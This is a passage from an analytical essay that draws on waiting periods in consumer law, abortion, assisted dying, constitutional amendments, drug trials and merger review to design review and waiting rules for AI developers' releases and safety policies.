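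Some buyers also didn't cancel because they didn't know they could. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. If every buyer had known about the right and been happy with the purchase, a spoken reminder would have made no difference. Sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But one seller admitted keeping quiet because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

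Inertia may stop even buyers who know their rights from cancelling. In one experiment, researchers gave some people a mug and others a candy bar, and about nine in ten in each group refused to swap. Sovern suggests that buyers become attached to a purchase in the same way, sometimes before it arrives, and look for reasons to believe they chose well. They may also sign because they expect to cancel later, then never get around to it. The direct evidence is thin. In the 1981 consumer survey, 87% of those who were less than very satisfied did nothing about it, but there were only 28 of them and most said they weren't that dissatisfied.

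Sovern offered a more hopeful possibility in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). Sellers who know that buyers can cancel may offer better deals, giving buyers less reason to do so. This is the deterrence effect from the first section. It seems doubtful here, though, because more than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right had cost them nothing or very little.

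The default might matter more than the length of the cooling-off period. Under the American rule, the sale stands unless the buyer acts. In the 1970s, consumer lawyers proposed instead that a buyer in a sale away from a shop would owe nothing until she confirmed the purchase in writing. Research at Deakin University in Australia gives this some support. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports that around 30% of consumers responded only when the seller contacted them to ask if they still wanted to opt in.

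### Undoing a release and waiting before one

In 1968, the US House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a borrower pledged a home as security, which would have created a waiting period. In negotiations with the Senate, this requirement became a right to cancel for three days afterwards. The official report of the negotiations gives no reason for the change.

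A borrower who has to wait can only imagine life with the loan or ask for advice, while a buyer with a right to cancel can try the product if it arrives in time. Many American sellers hold back delivery until the right expires, so the buyer can't try the product before the deadline. The European rule avoids this for goods by starting the cancellation period at delivery.

For AI, how much anyone can undo depends on the type of release. A developer can switch off a closed model that it hosts itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

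| Action | What the developer can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a hosted model | Everybody's access | Answers and code that users have already obtained |
| Publishing a model's weights | Its own offer to download them | Every copy that others have made |
| Using a model internally | Staff access | Code the model has written, and later models it helped to train |

With published weights, any protection therefore has to come from the wait before release. A hosted model is better suited to a short wait followed by a real chance to withdraw it, which would let the developer learn from public use. Withdrawal doesn't undo the harm a model has already done, so this approach suits models likely to cause small, visible failures rather than a single catastrophe.

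The consumer evidence suggests that a right to withdraw a model would often go unused. Like a buyer after a sale, the developer would be attached to its decision, and it would also have customers and revenue to lose. It may help to copy the consumer lawyers' default by approving a hosted model for only 30 days, after which access would end unless a named person confirmed the release in writing. This would prompt someone to review the first month's incidents, although a busy executive could sign without reading them.

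### Waiting periods before abortion

Many US states have required women to wait between receiving information about abortion and having one, most often for 24 hours. In 1992, in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the Supreme Court upheld such a wait in Pennsylvania on the ground that it helped to ensure a well-considered decision at a small cost. (The Court overturned *Casey* in 2022, which allowed states to ban abortion altogether.)

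In 2012, Utah became the first state to enforce a 72-hour wait for abortion. It also required the information visit to be in person. *Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (Roberts, Turok and Belusa, 2016) reports on a survey of 500 women at this visit, before they received the information. Of the 309 reached by telephone three weeks later, 86% had had an abortion, 8% were no longer seeking one, 3% had miscarried or found that they had not been pregnant, and 2% were still seeking an abortion. One woman was undecided, and another had passed her clinic's time limit because of the wait.

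At the first visit, the women answered survey questions about what they preferred and how sure they were. Their answers show the initial preferences and certainty of the 27 who were later no longer seeking an abortion, were undecided or had run out of time.

| Preference at the first visit | Share of all women surveyed | Number of the 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Having the baby | 5% | 11 |
| Abortion, but with some or much doubt | 25% | 9 |
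| Abortion, without doubt | 70% | 7 |

Before the wait began, 11 of the 27 already preferred to have the baby, so it is misleading to say they changed their minds. At most 16 of the 309 women, or 5%, moved away from abortion after preferring it. When women who were still pregnant explained why in their own words, about half said they just couldn't do it. Four said other people had supported them, which is the kind of new information that can arrive during a wait without anyone looking for it.

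Even the 5% may overstate the effect of the wait. Earlier studies found that 2% to 7% of women who came for an abortion in places with little or no wait did not have one, for reasons that included miscarriage. Roberts and colleagues had no comparison group in Utah, and more than a third of the women did not complete the second interview, so they cannot say how many would have changed their minds without the law.

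The law required a three-day wait, but the women who had an abortion waited eight days on average, mainly because of when appointments were available. The extra visit cost an average of $44, and 6% of the women had to tell somebody about the abortion to arrange the visit. Among the women who waited longer than the law required, 6% said they had wanted more time to think.

Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, separated the effect of waiting from that of making a second trip. Some states let women receive the information remotely, so they wait but travel only once, while others require two visits. If reflection changes decisions, both rules should reduce abortions. Myers compared states before and after they adopted each rule and found no substantial effect from one-trip waits. Two-trip waits reduced abortions by 8.9%, increased births by 1.5% and increased second-trimester abortions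 by 19.1%.

The rise in births was larger in poor counties and in those far from a clinic. This fits Myers's conclusion that the second trip stopped women who still wanted an abortion. The comparison is imperfect because two-trip rules also require in-person counseling, which might persuade some women not to have an abortion. But it is hard to see why counseling would be more persuasive to women who live farther away.

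In 2015, Tennessee began requiring two visits and a 48-hour wait before an abortion. Lindo and Pineda-Torres, whose work Myers summarizes, estimate that this raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 62%. They also found signs of a fall in the abortion rate, but this could be due to chance. An earlier study that Roberts and colleagues cite found that a similar Tennessee rule in 1979 and 1980 added $24 to the cost of an abortion, an increase of 48% for women on low incomes, and that more than three-quarters of patients saw no benefit in waiting.

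Supporters of these laws read the Utah figures differently. Steve Eliason, who sponsored the 72-hour law, told KQED nobody had expected everyone to change their mind. "Even if it's effective for a handful of people, what's the rush?" he asked. In *Utah's 72-hour waiting period prevents abortions*, Secular Pro-Life points to the 11 women who had wanted to keep their babies and asks who or what had brought them to the clinic. A woman under pressure from a partner or parent could use the three days to find help. Roberts and colleagues think at least some of these women were exploring their options.

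Opponents reply that clinics already encourage unsure patients to take more time, so the law mostly delays women who are sure. In a summary on The Society Pages, the Utah researchers call such laws "blunt instruments". The measurements can't settle this argument because the two sides disagree about which decision is the mistake, and therefore about h and L in the earlier cost test. Someone who believes that abortion ends a human life will accept a long wait for everyone if it changes one decision in a hundred, while someone who regards abortion as ordinary medical care will count the delays and the prevented abortions as harm.

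### The 15-day wait in assisted dying

Oregon's Death with Dignity Act of 1997 lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to mentally competent adults who are likely to die within six months. Patients had to make two oral requests at least 15 days apart, and also a written one. California's End of Life Option Act, which took effect in 2016, adopted the same 15-day wait. The wait gives patients time to reconsider an irreversible decision, since they may be depressed or under pressure from relatives. But some patients have less than 15 days to live when they first ask.

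The health provider Kaiser Permanente followed patients in Southern California during the first year of the state's assisted dying law. Doctors found 176 of the 379 who inquired eligible, according to HealthDay's *Three quarters receiving End of Life Option Act drugs take them* (2017). Compassion & Choices' *Participation in California End of Life Option Act Dips Slightly* reports that a third of the patients who asked for the drugs died before they completed the process, including 21% who died during the 15-day wait. The group campaigns for assisted dying and used these figures to argue for a shorter wait. A doctor told KFF Health News that some other patients lived through the wait but could no longer make the second request because they had become unable to make decisions or fallen into a coma.

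For these patients, the wait had the same effect as a refusal, although no doctor had judged their request unsound. In 2019, Oregon kept its 15-day wait but let doctors waive it for a patient who would not live that long (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Oregon allows doctors to waive aid in dying wait period*, 2019). According to an Oregon Legislature analysis, the patient's record must contain a medically confirmed certificate that death is imminent. California instead cut the wait to 48 hours for everyone from January 2022.

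Oregon's solution keeps the wait for most patients, but it requires a doctor to predict when a patient will die, and a patient who outlives the prediction has skipped the safeguard. California's rule doesn't depend on a prediction, and it shortened the process for a large majority. According to the California Department of Public Health's *California End of Life Option Act 2025 Data Report* (2026), 82.5% of the people who made both requests and received a prescription in 2025 made the requests between 48 hours and 14 days apart, a shorter wait than the old rule allowed.

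Critics thought California had removed a protection that patients needed. A witness for the League of United Latin American Citizens pointed out in Angelus News that the governor had frozen licenses for new hospices because some doctors had falsely told patients they were dying, and that he signed the change a day later. The new law also dropped a final statement that patients used to sign 48 hours before taking the drugs. When some doctors proposed a 48-hour wait in Oregon, opponents raised a similar objection about safeguards promised to voters, according to The Lund Report's *Senators hear passionate arguments over how terminally ill patients end their lives* (2025).

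Use of the California law rose by 47% in 2022, and Compassion & Choices attributes most of the increase to the shorter wait. That is plausible, but the increase doesn't show whether the additional decisions were good ones. Patients can still reconsider after receiving a prescription, which is some reassurance. The department reports that 66.2% of the 10,213 people who received a prescription between 2016 and 2025 died from taking the drugs. In the Kaiser study, those who took the drugs did so a median of nine days after the prescription. Most patients therefore still had time to reflect, but they chose how long and already had permission to act.

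An urgent security repair to an AI system may come too late if it has to wait, just as a patient may die before a waiting period ends. A waiver like Oregon's would apply when the harm is likely to occur before the wait ends, and would require someone other than the proposer to confirm this in writing.

### Who should have to wait

The Utah survey gives a rough idea of what a targeted wait could achieve. About 30% of the women either preferred to have the baby or had doubts about abortion, and they make up 20 of the 27 in the table. A wait for this group alone would have covered those 20 and spared the other 70% of women the delay.

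The same approach would increase the net gain in the earlier invented example. Suppose the company makes 100 changes a year, of which five are harmful. A 14-day wait for all of them has an expected benefit of $10 million, and delaying the 95 good changes costs $6.65 million, for a net gain of $3.35 million. If the company can pick out 30 doubtful changes that include four of the five harmful ones, and delays only those 30, the expected benefit is $8 million. Delaying the 26 good changes among them costs $1.82 million, so the net gain rises to $6.18 million.

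Picking the right 30 is difficult. The women in Utah had little reason to hide their doubts from researchers, because their answers did not affect how long they waited. An engineer who can skip a two-week wait by saying she is certain will usually say so. A company should therefore rely on facts that the proposer can't easily manipulate, such as whether anyone can undo the change, whether it weakens a safeguard, or whether any reviewer disagreed. Some harmful changes will still look routine and escape the wait, so when one such mistake could be catastrophic, it may be better to make everyone wait.

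### How to read a low rate of changed decisions

Suppose that an AI company makes every proposal wait two weeks, and that it changes or stops only two of 200 in a year. Its managers might conclude that the proposals were sound, or that nobody used the wait to examine them. The rate alone cannot show which, because it is the product of two unknowns. If reviewers stop only harmful proposals, the rate of changed decisions is

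h × d

where h is again the share of harmful proposals and d the chance that the wait stops one. A rate of 1% could mean that 2% of proposals are harmful and the wait stops half of them, or that 20% are harmful and it stops one in 20.

The company could estimate d by submitting proposals with known flaws, for example 20 of them, without telling the reviewers which they were. It would withdraw any that the reviewers approved before they took effect. If the reviewers stopped ten, d would be about 50%, and the two real proposals they stopped would imply about four harmful ones in the 200, of which two got through. If they stopped only one of the 20, there would be about 40 harmful proposals, of which 38 got through. These estimates are loose because there are so few planted flaws, and they would undercount the harmful proposals if planted flaws are easier to find than real ones.

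Incidents after approval are another check, as they were after Anthropic's first 24-hour hold. If few approved proposals cause trouble, most were probably sound. This check is too slow for a rare catastrophe, and it works only if the company keeps looking for harm after approval. The company would at least be able to detect rubber-stamping within days if it recorded who opened the file, what tests they ran and what they asked.

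A high withdrawal rate can also mislead. Waiting periods that require two trips reduced abortions, but apparently by making them harder to get. If an AI company's wait comes with long forms, engineers may abandon useful repairs along with bad ideas, and the number of dropped proposals will look like evidence of careful thought. Following Myers's comparison, the company could test for this by giving some teams the wait without the forms. It could also ask proposers on the first day how sure they are, as in the Utah study, and ask those who withdraw why.

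This requires records that start when the waiting period starts. California's report on assisted dying counts people only after they have made both requests, so it omits anyone who died, lost capacity or changed their mind between the two. Similarly, a company that logs only the proposals that reach a final decision would not know how many its engineers had dropped during the wait.

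## Two votes separated by time in legislatures

Patients who want lethal drugs under Oregon's law have to ask for them twice, so a patient who changes her mind doesn't have to do anything to stop the process. Similarly, many legislatures can change a constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a wait between the votes. Anthropic's 14-day wait, by contrast, doesn't require a second decision on day 15.

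### What separates the two votes

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, amends the constitution by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. The newly elected members can adopt or reject the pending text but can't rewrite it. According to the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, the gap leaves time to reflect and think through the consequences. It also gives voters some influence, because they choose who casts the second vote.

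Finland has a similar rule, but parliament can skip the election if five-sixths of those voting declare the change urgent. In Massachusetts and Indiana, an amendment goes to the voters only after two successive legislatures have approved it. Other countries separate the votes by a fixed number of months. Most of the table below comes from *Förstärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende* (2023), in which a Swedish parliamentary committee, 2020 års grundlagskommitté, compared the rules across the Nordic countries and the European Union.

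| Country | Minimum gap between the votes | Requirement at the second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, until April 2027 | A general election | A simple majority |
| Finland | A general election | Two-thirds of the votes cast |
| Netherlands | An election to the lower house | Two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber |
| Italy | Three months | More than half of all members of each chamber |
| Lithuania | Three months | Two-thirds of all members |

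After a three-month gap, mostly the same people vote again, so a different result has to come from new facts, outside pressure or second thoughts. An election between the votes can also replace the people, but it makes the length of the wait somewhat arbitrary. *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* (Karpmyr, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Riksdag gave final approval to a new rule on dismissing its ombudsmen, which had been pending since June 2023. A week later, the Riksdag made abortion a constitutional right. The first vote on that change was on May 20, 2026 (Riksdag, *Yes to constitutional amendments on abortion, citizenship and freedom of association*, 2026), less than six months earlier. The difference in waiting time came from the electoral calendar and had little to do with which change needed more thought.

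Sweden has decided that separating two votes by a gap and an election does not protect its constitution enough. Under the old rule, a bare majority could amend the constitution by voting for the change before and after one election, even an early one. In *Defending Democracy*, the constitutional lawyer Mikael Ruotsi explains that the government ordered a review after other European countries had undermined their courts, an obvious reference to Hungary and Poland. From April 1, 2027, the second vote will need the support of two-thirds of all members. The first vote must also normally take place at least four months before the election, according to a Riksdag summary.

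A longer wait would do little to stop a party determined to weaken the courts, because the party will probably still want to do so after the election. The two-thirds requirement means it would now also need to persuade many of its opponents.

### Massachusetts reverses itself

In early 2004, Massachusetts was under a court order to let same-sex couples marry from May 17, which would make it the first US state to do so. In March, after three contentious rounds of debate, lawmakers voted 105 to 92 for a compromise amendment. It would have limited marriage to heterosexual couples but created civil unions identical to marriage in all but name, according to The Boston Pilot's *Amendment defeated after marriage advocates withdraw support*. On September 14, 2005, the next legislature rejected the same amendment by 157 to 39.

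Between the two votes, about 6,600 same-sex couples married in what Belluck (2005), in *Massachusetts Rejects Bill to Eliminate Gay Marriage*, calls a largely conflict-free year. Brian Lees, a Republican senator who had co-sponsored the amendment, no longer saw a need for it. In a statement quoted in the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Massachusetts Rejects Same-Sex Marriage Ban*, he said "Gay marriage has begun, and life has not changed" for most people. Lees had been there for the first vote, so new members can't fully explain the changed result.

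Belluck reports that lawmakers had also seen colleagues win re-election after supporting same-sex marriage, which made it safer for others to support it.

But not all 157 lawmakers who voted against the amendment had come to accept same-sex marriage. Baptist Press reports that conservatives abandoned it too, because they hoped to pass a stricter one in 2008 that did not create civil unions. The gap between the two votes gave both supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage time to find an alternative they preferred to the compromise.

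Calmer thought is harder to detect. According to CBS News' *Same-Sex Marriage Win In Boston*, hundreds of protesters came to the state house in 2004 and lawmakers argued for many hours, while the 2005 debate took less than two hours. The mood had clearly changed, but people may have calmed down because the same-sex weddings caused so little trouble, in which case the delay alone would have achieved much less.

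The wait was unusually informative because same-sex marriage, which the amendment would have banned, continued throughout, so lawmakers could observe its effects before deciding whether to end it. A wait before allowing something new is much less informative, since only the old arrangement is in force. If an AI company proposes to remove a safeguard and waits 60 days, it will learn more about operating with the safeguard but get no direct evidence of what removing it would do.

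### Indiana has to start again

Indiana tried twice to add a ban on same-sex marriage to its constitution. The legislature approved the first version in 2005, but Democrats won control of the House in 2006 and the measure failed, according to Ballotpedia's *Indiana Marriage Amendment (2010)*. The new members are the most likely reason it failed.

The second attempt passed in 2011 and came up for its second approval in January 2014. The first of its two sentences limited marriage to one man and one woman, and the second banned any legal status "substantially similar" to marriage, which would have ruled out civil unions. Indiana Public Media's *Indiana House Changes HJR-3 To Restart Ratification Process* (2019) describes how 23 Republicans joined 29 Democrats in the House to delete the second sentence. The House then passed the shorter version 57 to 40, and the Senate followed in February,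 32 to 17.

Indiana requires two separately elected legislatures to pass identical text. Ayer (2014) explains that the deletion therefore postponed the whole process, even though both chambers had voted for a ban on same-sex marriage. Voters could not decide on the shorter version before 2016. The delay was decisive because the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in June 2015.

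Public reaction seems to have mattered most. An observer quoted by WFYI (2014) said that almost every legislator who switched sides mentioned a conversation that had helped change their mind. Megan Robertson, who ran the campaign against the amendment, told BuzzFeed that tens of thousands of people had shared their stories with lawmakers and the public. She had an interest in crediting the campaign, but she also said that six months earlier she would have thought the result impossible, which suggests that the change came late in the three-year gap between the votes.

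Some lawmakers had also found a fault in the text. Kevin Mahan, a Republican, said that if legislators could not understand exactly what the second sentence meant, voters could hardly be expected to, Indiana Public Media reports. The sentence had been there in 2011, so legislators seem to have caught a problem on the second reading that was missed or ignored on the first.

The legal background was also changing. In January 2014, law professor Daniel Conkle predicted that federal courts might soon recognize a right to same-sex marriage and that the amendment would probably only delay it (Indiana University, *Marriage amendment invites confusion, unintended consequences*, 2014).

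The rule about identical text may have made it easier to change course. A Republican who had become uneasy could vote to delete one sentence, vote for the rest, and tell supporters that he still favored a ban. Governor Mike Pence pressed the Senate to restore the sentence so that the amendment would reach the ballot that year, but Republican senators decided against it in a private meeting.

### How often the second vote fails

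The Massachusetts and Indiana cases are well known because the result changed between votes, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. In November 2026, the new Riksdag voted on all seven packages of amendments pending from the previous electoral term, a small but complete set, and adopted them all.

Second votes sometimes fail in the Nordic countries. In 2014, Finland's parliament approved a change to the section of the constitution on parliamentary elections and left it pending. After the election, the new parliament rejected it by 143 votes to 17, according to the Finnish Parliament's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2015 rd* (2015). The constitutional committee had recommended rejecting it.

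A required second vote can influence a proposal before the first vote, even if the second vote almost always succeeds. The judge Anders Eka argues in *Att ändra grundlag med hjälp av parlamentariska kommittéer* that a Swedish party takes a political risk if it forces an amendment through with a narrow majority shortly before an election. It needs support that will survive a change of government. Parties therefore usually negotiate in a committee first, and Eka says that amendments have in principle required agreement from the main party on each side.

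Eka sees a similar effect in Sweden's referendum rule. Since 1980, a third of the Riksdag's members have been able to force a referendum on a pending amendment, held on the same day as the election. Sweden has never held one, but the possibility gives parties a reason to secure two-thirds support from the start.

The latest amendment rule shows how broad agreement can protect a proposal when a party changes its position during the process. In 2023, every member of the committee that proposed the rule supported it, including two from the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing party. By October 2025, the party wanted a referendum, but the request got 70 of the 117 votes it needed, according to the Riksdag (2025). All 61 Sweden Democrats who took part in the second vote a year later opposed the amendment, but the coalition supporting it was large enough that it still passed comfortably.

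The Swedish record therefore supports the earlier idea that a delay can deter weak proposals. It offers much less support for the official purpose of the gap, since seven approvals out of seven give no sign that members reconsidered between the votes, although they may have done so and reached the same conclusion.

### When the delay becomes a ritual

Some legislatures delay ordinary bills too. Colorado's constitution requires each chamber to read every bill aloud in full on two different days, unless all the members present agree to skip the reading. On March 11, 2019, the state Senate had a bill of 2,023 pages to read. Staff had several computers read different parts of it aloud at the same time, each at about 650 words a minute.

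Nobody could understand the sound coming from the computers. The Republican leader, Chris Holbert, asked the Senate's president to slow them down, but the president refused. According to the Colorado Supreme Court, between four and six computers ran for about four hours. At full speed throughout, they would have read roughly 620,000 to 940,000 words, which would take one person about 70 to 100 hours at an ordinary 150 words a minute.

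Three Republican senators sued the next morning. In *Markwell v. Cooke* (2021), the state supreme court ruled 4–3 that the Senate had not complied with the reading requirement. The court accepted that there were different ways to comply but said the "cacophony" was not one of them, according to the passage quoted by Justia. It also held that a lower court was wrong to tell the legislature how to read its bills. The three dissenters complained that the majority had not explained what counts as reading, Courthouse News reports. By then, the case had cost taxpayers more than $53,000, according to The Colorado Sun (2021).

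Although the court could require bills to be read aloud intelligibly, it couldn't make anyone listen. Few senators would sit through 70 hours of legal text, and those who want to study a bill can read it on paper. The reading requirement is now mostly useful for delay. Any single member can insist on it, so the minority can use a long bill to hold up other business, which gives the majority a strong reason to look for a way around the rule.

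New York's constitution gives legislators three days with the final text of a bill before they vote, but the governor can waive the wait by sending a message of necessity. The message only has to set out facts that, in the governor's opinion, require an immediate vote. A governor who wants the bill to pass is a poor judge of whether it needs more scrutiny. In January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook shooting, the governor used a message of necessity to let the legislature pass a gun control law without the wait. The law may have been a good one, but a cooling-off rule should be most useful soon after an event like that.

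Finland's urgency rule is a better model than either of these. It requires a five-sixths vote to waive the wait, so one member alone can't block the waiver, and a government can't grant it without the support of much of the opposition. An AI company could similarly require five-sixths of a review panel to agree before anyone skips a wait, provided that the proposer's own team holds less than five-sixths of the seats.

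### Rules and political habits

Constitutional rules also work differently in different places. In *Does the constitutional amendment rule matter at all?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton argue that a country's amendment culture is a better predictor of how often it changes its constitution than the formal difficulty of doing so. They use "amendment culture" to mean shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable, whatever the particular proposal. The Swedish committee cites their paper as evidence that scholars disagree about which formal requirements are the most demanding, and even about whether this can be judged from the rules alone.

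The committee's own comparison of three countries suggests the same. Austria can make limited amendments with a two-thirds majority in one chamber, and has done so almost every year since the 1970s. Hungary also needs two-thirds in a single chamber, but of all members rather than those present, and it had amended its 2011 constitution about ten times by 2023. Poland needs two-thirds in the lower house, a 30-day wait and the consent of a second chamber, and it had amended its 1997 constitution only twice. The wait and the second chamber's consent could explain part of the gap, but the committee warns against firm conclusions because the countries differ in so many other ways.

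If habit matters this much, a company that often rewrites its commitments will probably get changes through two votes easily. Outsiders could learn more from how it handled earlier changes than from the wording of the procedure.

### Two votes on an AI company's rules

AI developers have texts that serve a purpose similar to that of a constitution. A safety policy sets out what the company must do before it trains or uses a more capable model. A model's written principles describe how it should behave, and the company may train the model to follow them. The company's leaders can usually change either text when they like.

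A second vote would change the default at expiry, because the old text would stay in force unless somebody acted again. How much this helps depends on whether the second vote is really a new decision. Suppose that a panel approves a harmful change with probability p. In a share r of cases, the second vote simply repeats the first, and in the rest the panel judges the text afresh with the same chance of error. The chance that the second vote stops a harmful change that passed the first is then

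d = (1 − r)(1 − p)

If the panel approves 60% of harmful changes each time it considers them afresh, a completely fresh second vote stops 40% of those that passed the first. If four out of five second votes repeat the first, it stops only 8%. A fresh vote also blocks more good changes. If the panel approves 90% of good changes each time, a fresh second vote blocks 10% of those that had passed, compared with 2% when four out of five votes are repeats.

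A legislature can rely partly on elections to lower r. A company has no such elections, so it would have to bring in different people deliberately, such as by giving the second vote to outside directors and to safety staff who did not draft the change. The company could also generate the kind of new evidence that Massachusetts got by accident. For a model's principles, engineers could train a test version on the proposed text and compare its behavior with that of the current model. For a safety policy, reviewers could apply the old and new texts to the company's last 20 decisions and list every case where the results differ.

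Publishing the exact text after the first vote would let outsiders find problems, as they did in Indiana. A vague announcement would be much less useful, since Indiana's lawmakers turned against one sentence. The date of the second vote should also be public, because people are more likely to object if they know when the decision is coming.

The company would need a rule for edits made during the waiting period. If any edit restarts a 60-day wait, reviewers who find a small fault on day 50 may be tempted to approve the faulty text. If edits never restart the wait, the proposer could present a harmless draft first and add the controversial part later. One compromise would be to allow edits that keep more of the old safeguards than the first text did without a new wait, but restart it for any other substantive change. Someone other than the proposer would have to decide which kind of edit it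 was, because even a deletion can weaken a safeguard if it removes a condition.

Requiring two votes is less likely to stop a decision driven by a lasting commercial motive. If Anthropic had needed a second vote 60 days later to drop its promise to pause training, that vote would probably have had the same result. But staff, customers and governments would have had two months to object before the change took effect.

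A company could also abolish the two-vote rule itself, so the rule would have to cover its own repeal. Sweden's does in practice, since the Riksdag had to pass the new amendment procedure twice under the old one. A bigger difference between companies and legislatures is enforcement. Colorado's senators could go to court the morning after their colleagues ignored the constitution, but employees whose company skipped the second vote on a voluntary policy would usually have no such remedy unless a contract or law required that vote.

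## Thirty-day clocks for clinical trials and mergers

A company must normally wait 30 days before starting a US drug trial or completing a large merger, while specialists at a federal agency examine the plan. If they do nothing in that time, the company may go ahead. A company that goes ahead early breaks federal law, unlike an AI company that skips a wait it has imposed on itself.

### Before a drug trial

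Before testing a new drug on people, a US developer files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application covers how the developer makes the drug, what happened in animal tests and how the trial will work. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA orders a clinical hold. The FDA can also allow an earlier start.

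Reviewers can raise concerns at any time, but the developer is free to ignore them unless the FDA also orders a hold. It can do so if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the researchers are unqualified, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risks. Because of this last ground, reviewers can stop a trial without proving that the drug is dangerous.

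Reviewers normally try to settle a problem with the developer before they order a hold, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. After ordering one, the FDA has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. The developer has to answer every point, and the FDA then has 30 days to review the answer. A trial can ordinarily start if the FDA stays silent, but after a hold the developer has to wait for permission.

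Reviewers sometimes use the whole period. Landenberger (2020) reports in *Study in a box* that Pharmacyte Biotech applied on September 2, 2020, to test a treatment for pancreatic cancer and announced on October 2, day 30, that the FDA had put the trial on hold.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Reviewers most often cited problems with chemistry and manufacturing, followed by problems with the trial plan and then animal test results. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The rate has probably varied since, and Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* later reported that holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high.

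The 8.9% leaves out applications that developers corrected after a conversation with reviewers. But it includes trials that might have harmed nobody, since many developers could have avoided a hold by following published guidelines. The count therefore doesn't measure d, the chance that the wait stops a harmful proposal. It does show that reviewers can find serious faults and act on them within 30 days, which was much less clear for the waits in consumer and abortion law.

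Some of the faults are easy to fix. The FDA gives the example of a plan to dose every volunteer at once with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. If the researchers stagger the doses, they can stop before dosing the others if the first volunteer reacts badly. The 30-day wait doesn't have to catch every problem, because an early trial exposes few people, reviewers will learn more from the trial, and the FDA can suspend it later. Opening an AI model to staff in stages could help in a similar way, but a public release to millions of people is much less like an early drug trial.

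### Before a merger

Until the 1970s, American companies could complete a merger before the government had examined it. Consumers might pay higher prices while a legal challenge went through the courts, and even when the government won, judges often would not break up the merged company. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large deals and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them.

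The buyer and seller normally both file. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division read the filings and agree on which of them will investigate a deal that looks suspicious. Before the 30 days end, that agency can make a "second request" for documents and data. The companies then can't complete the deal until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. Cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares, have shorter waiting periods.

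The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, shows how few deals get this far.

| Stage | Deals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deals in which the agencies could make a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Deals that one agency took on for an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Deals that drew a second request | 41 | 2.1% |

In each of the previous nine years, between 1.6% and 3.0% of deals received a second request. Most companies therefore wait briefly and get no further questions. Most mergers probably don't threaten competition, and the staff read every filing, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agencies approve the rest without scrutiny.

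Unlike the FDA, the merger agencies have to persuade a judge if the companies refuse to back down. In 2025, the FTC sued to block Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve. According to the FTC, they were the only two companies with ongoing trials of a device for a potentially fatal heart condition. A judge blocked the purchase temporarily, and the companies abandoned it. In another case, over coatings for medical devices, the court ruled against the FTC, though the lawsuit had already led the buyer to sell part of its own coatings business.

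The threat of a lawsuit is often enough to stop or change a merger. The two agencies took action against 18 deals during the year, and only five began as contested lawsuits. The companies abandoned four of the other 13, restructured four and reached settlements on five. An AI regulator that needed a court order could also get many changes through negotiation, as long as developers thought it might win in court.

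Companies that don't wait can be fined up to $53,088 a day. Some start combining their businesses early without formally closing the deal, which lawyers call gun jumping. In one case, the oil company EP Energy let its buyer and an affiliate take over much of its daily business before the wait had ended, and the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. A similar rule for AI would have to define which preparations count as starting early. A developer might not have released its new model, for example, but already be using it to run customers' software.

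### When everyone has to wait the full time

The merger agencies can end the 30 days early if the companies ask. They granted 78% of requests from fiscal year 2016 to 2019 but only eight of 2,983 from 2022 to 2024, so almost every company had to wait the full time. The share of deals that received second requests fell from 2.7% in the first period to 2.1% in the second, though it should have risen if the extra days had helped reviewers find suspicious deals.

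This is a rough comparison, because the mix of deals and the people running the agencies also changed. But the result makes sense, because the agencies would normally end a wait early only when they had no more questions about a deal, so further waiting would add no scrutiny. They began to grant more requests again in 2025, though still fewer than a third.

For AI oversight, this supports letting reviewers end a wait early once they finish their review. It applies only to waits that exist for review, not to those meant to slow progress, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait.

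### Deals too small to report

Companies don't have to report every merger. In 2025, the minimum value for a reportable deal rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million, and Congress has exempted some types of deal that seem unlikely to harm competition. The agencies can still challenge an exempt deal, but they have to learn of it from the news, a competitor or a customer.

Only two of the 18 deals the agencies acted against in fiscal year 2025 had gone unreported. This may be because small mergers are rarely harmful, or because the agencies rarely notice the harmful ones. Of the 347 reported deals worth less than $200 million, the smallest group, four drew a second request. Some deals just below the reporting threshold would presumably need a closer look too, so the exemption probably lets a few harmful mergers through while sparing many small companies the paperwork and the wait.

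A series of deals can also matter more than any one of them. The FTC alleged that Edwards completed its purchase of another heart-device company, JC Medical, 24 hours before signing the deal with JenaValve. JC Medical was the next closest to getting a competing device approved. A reviewer who looked at only one purchase would have missed that Edwards was buying both rivals. Small AI updates that each escape a waiting period could add up in the same way, and annawang's proposal is designed to prevent this.

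### Approvals just before a deadline

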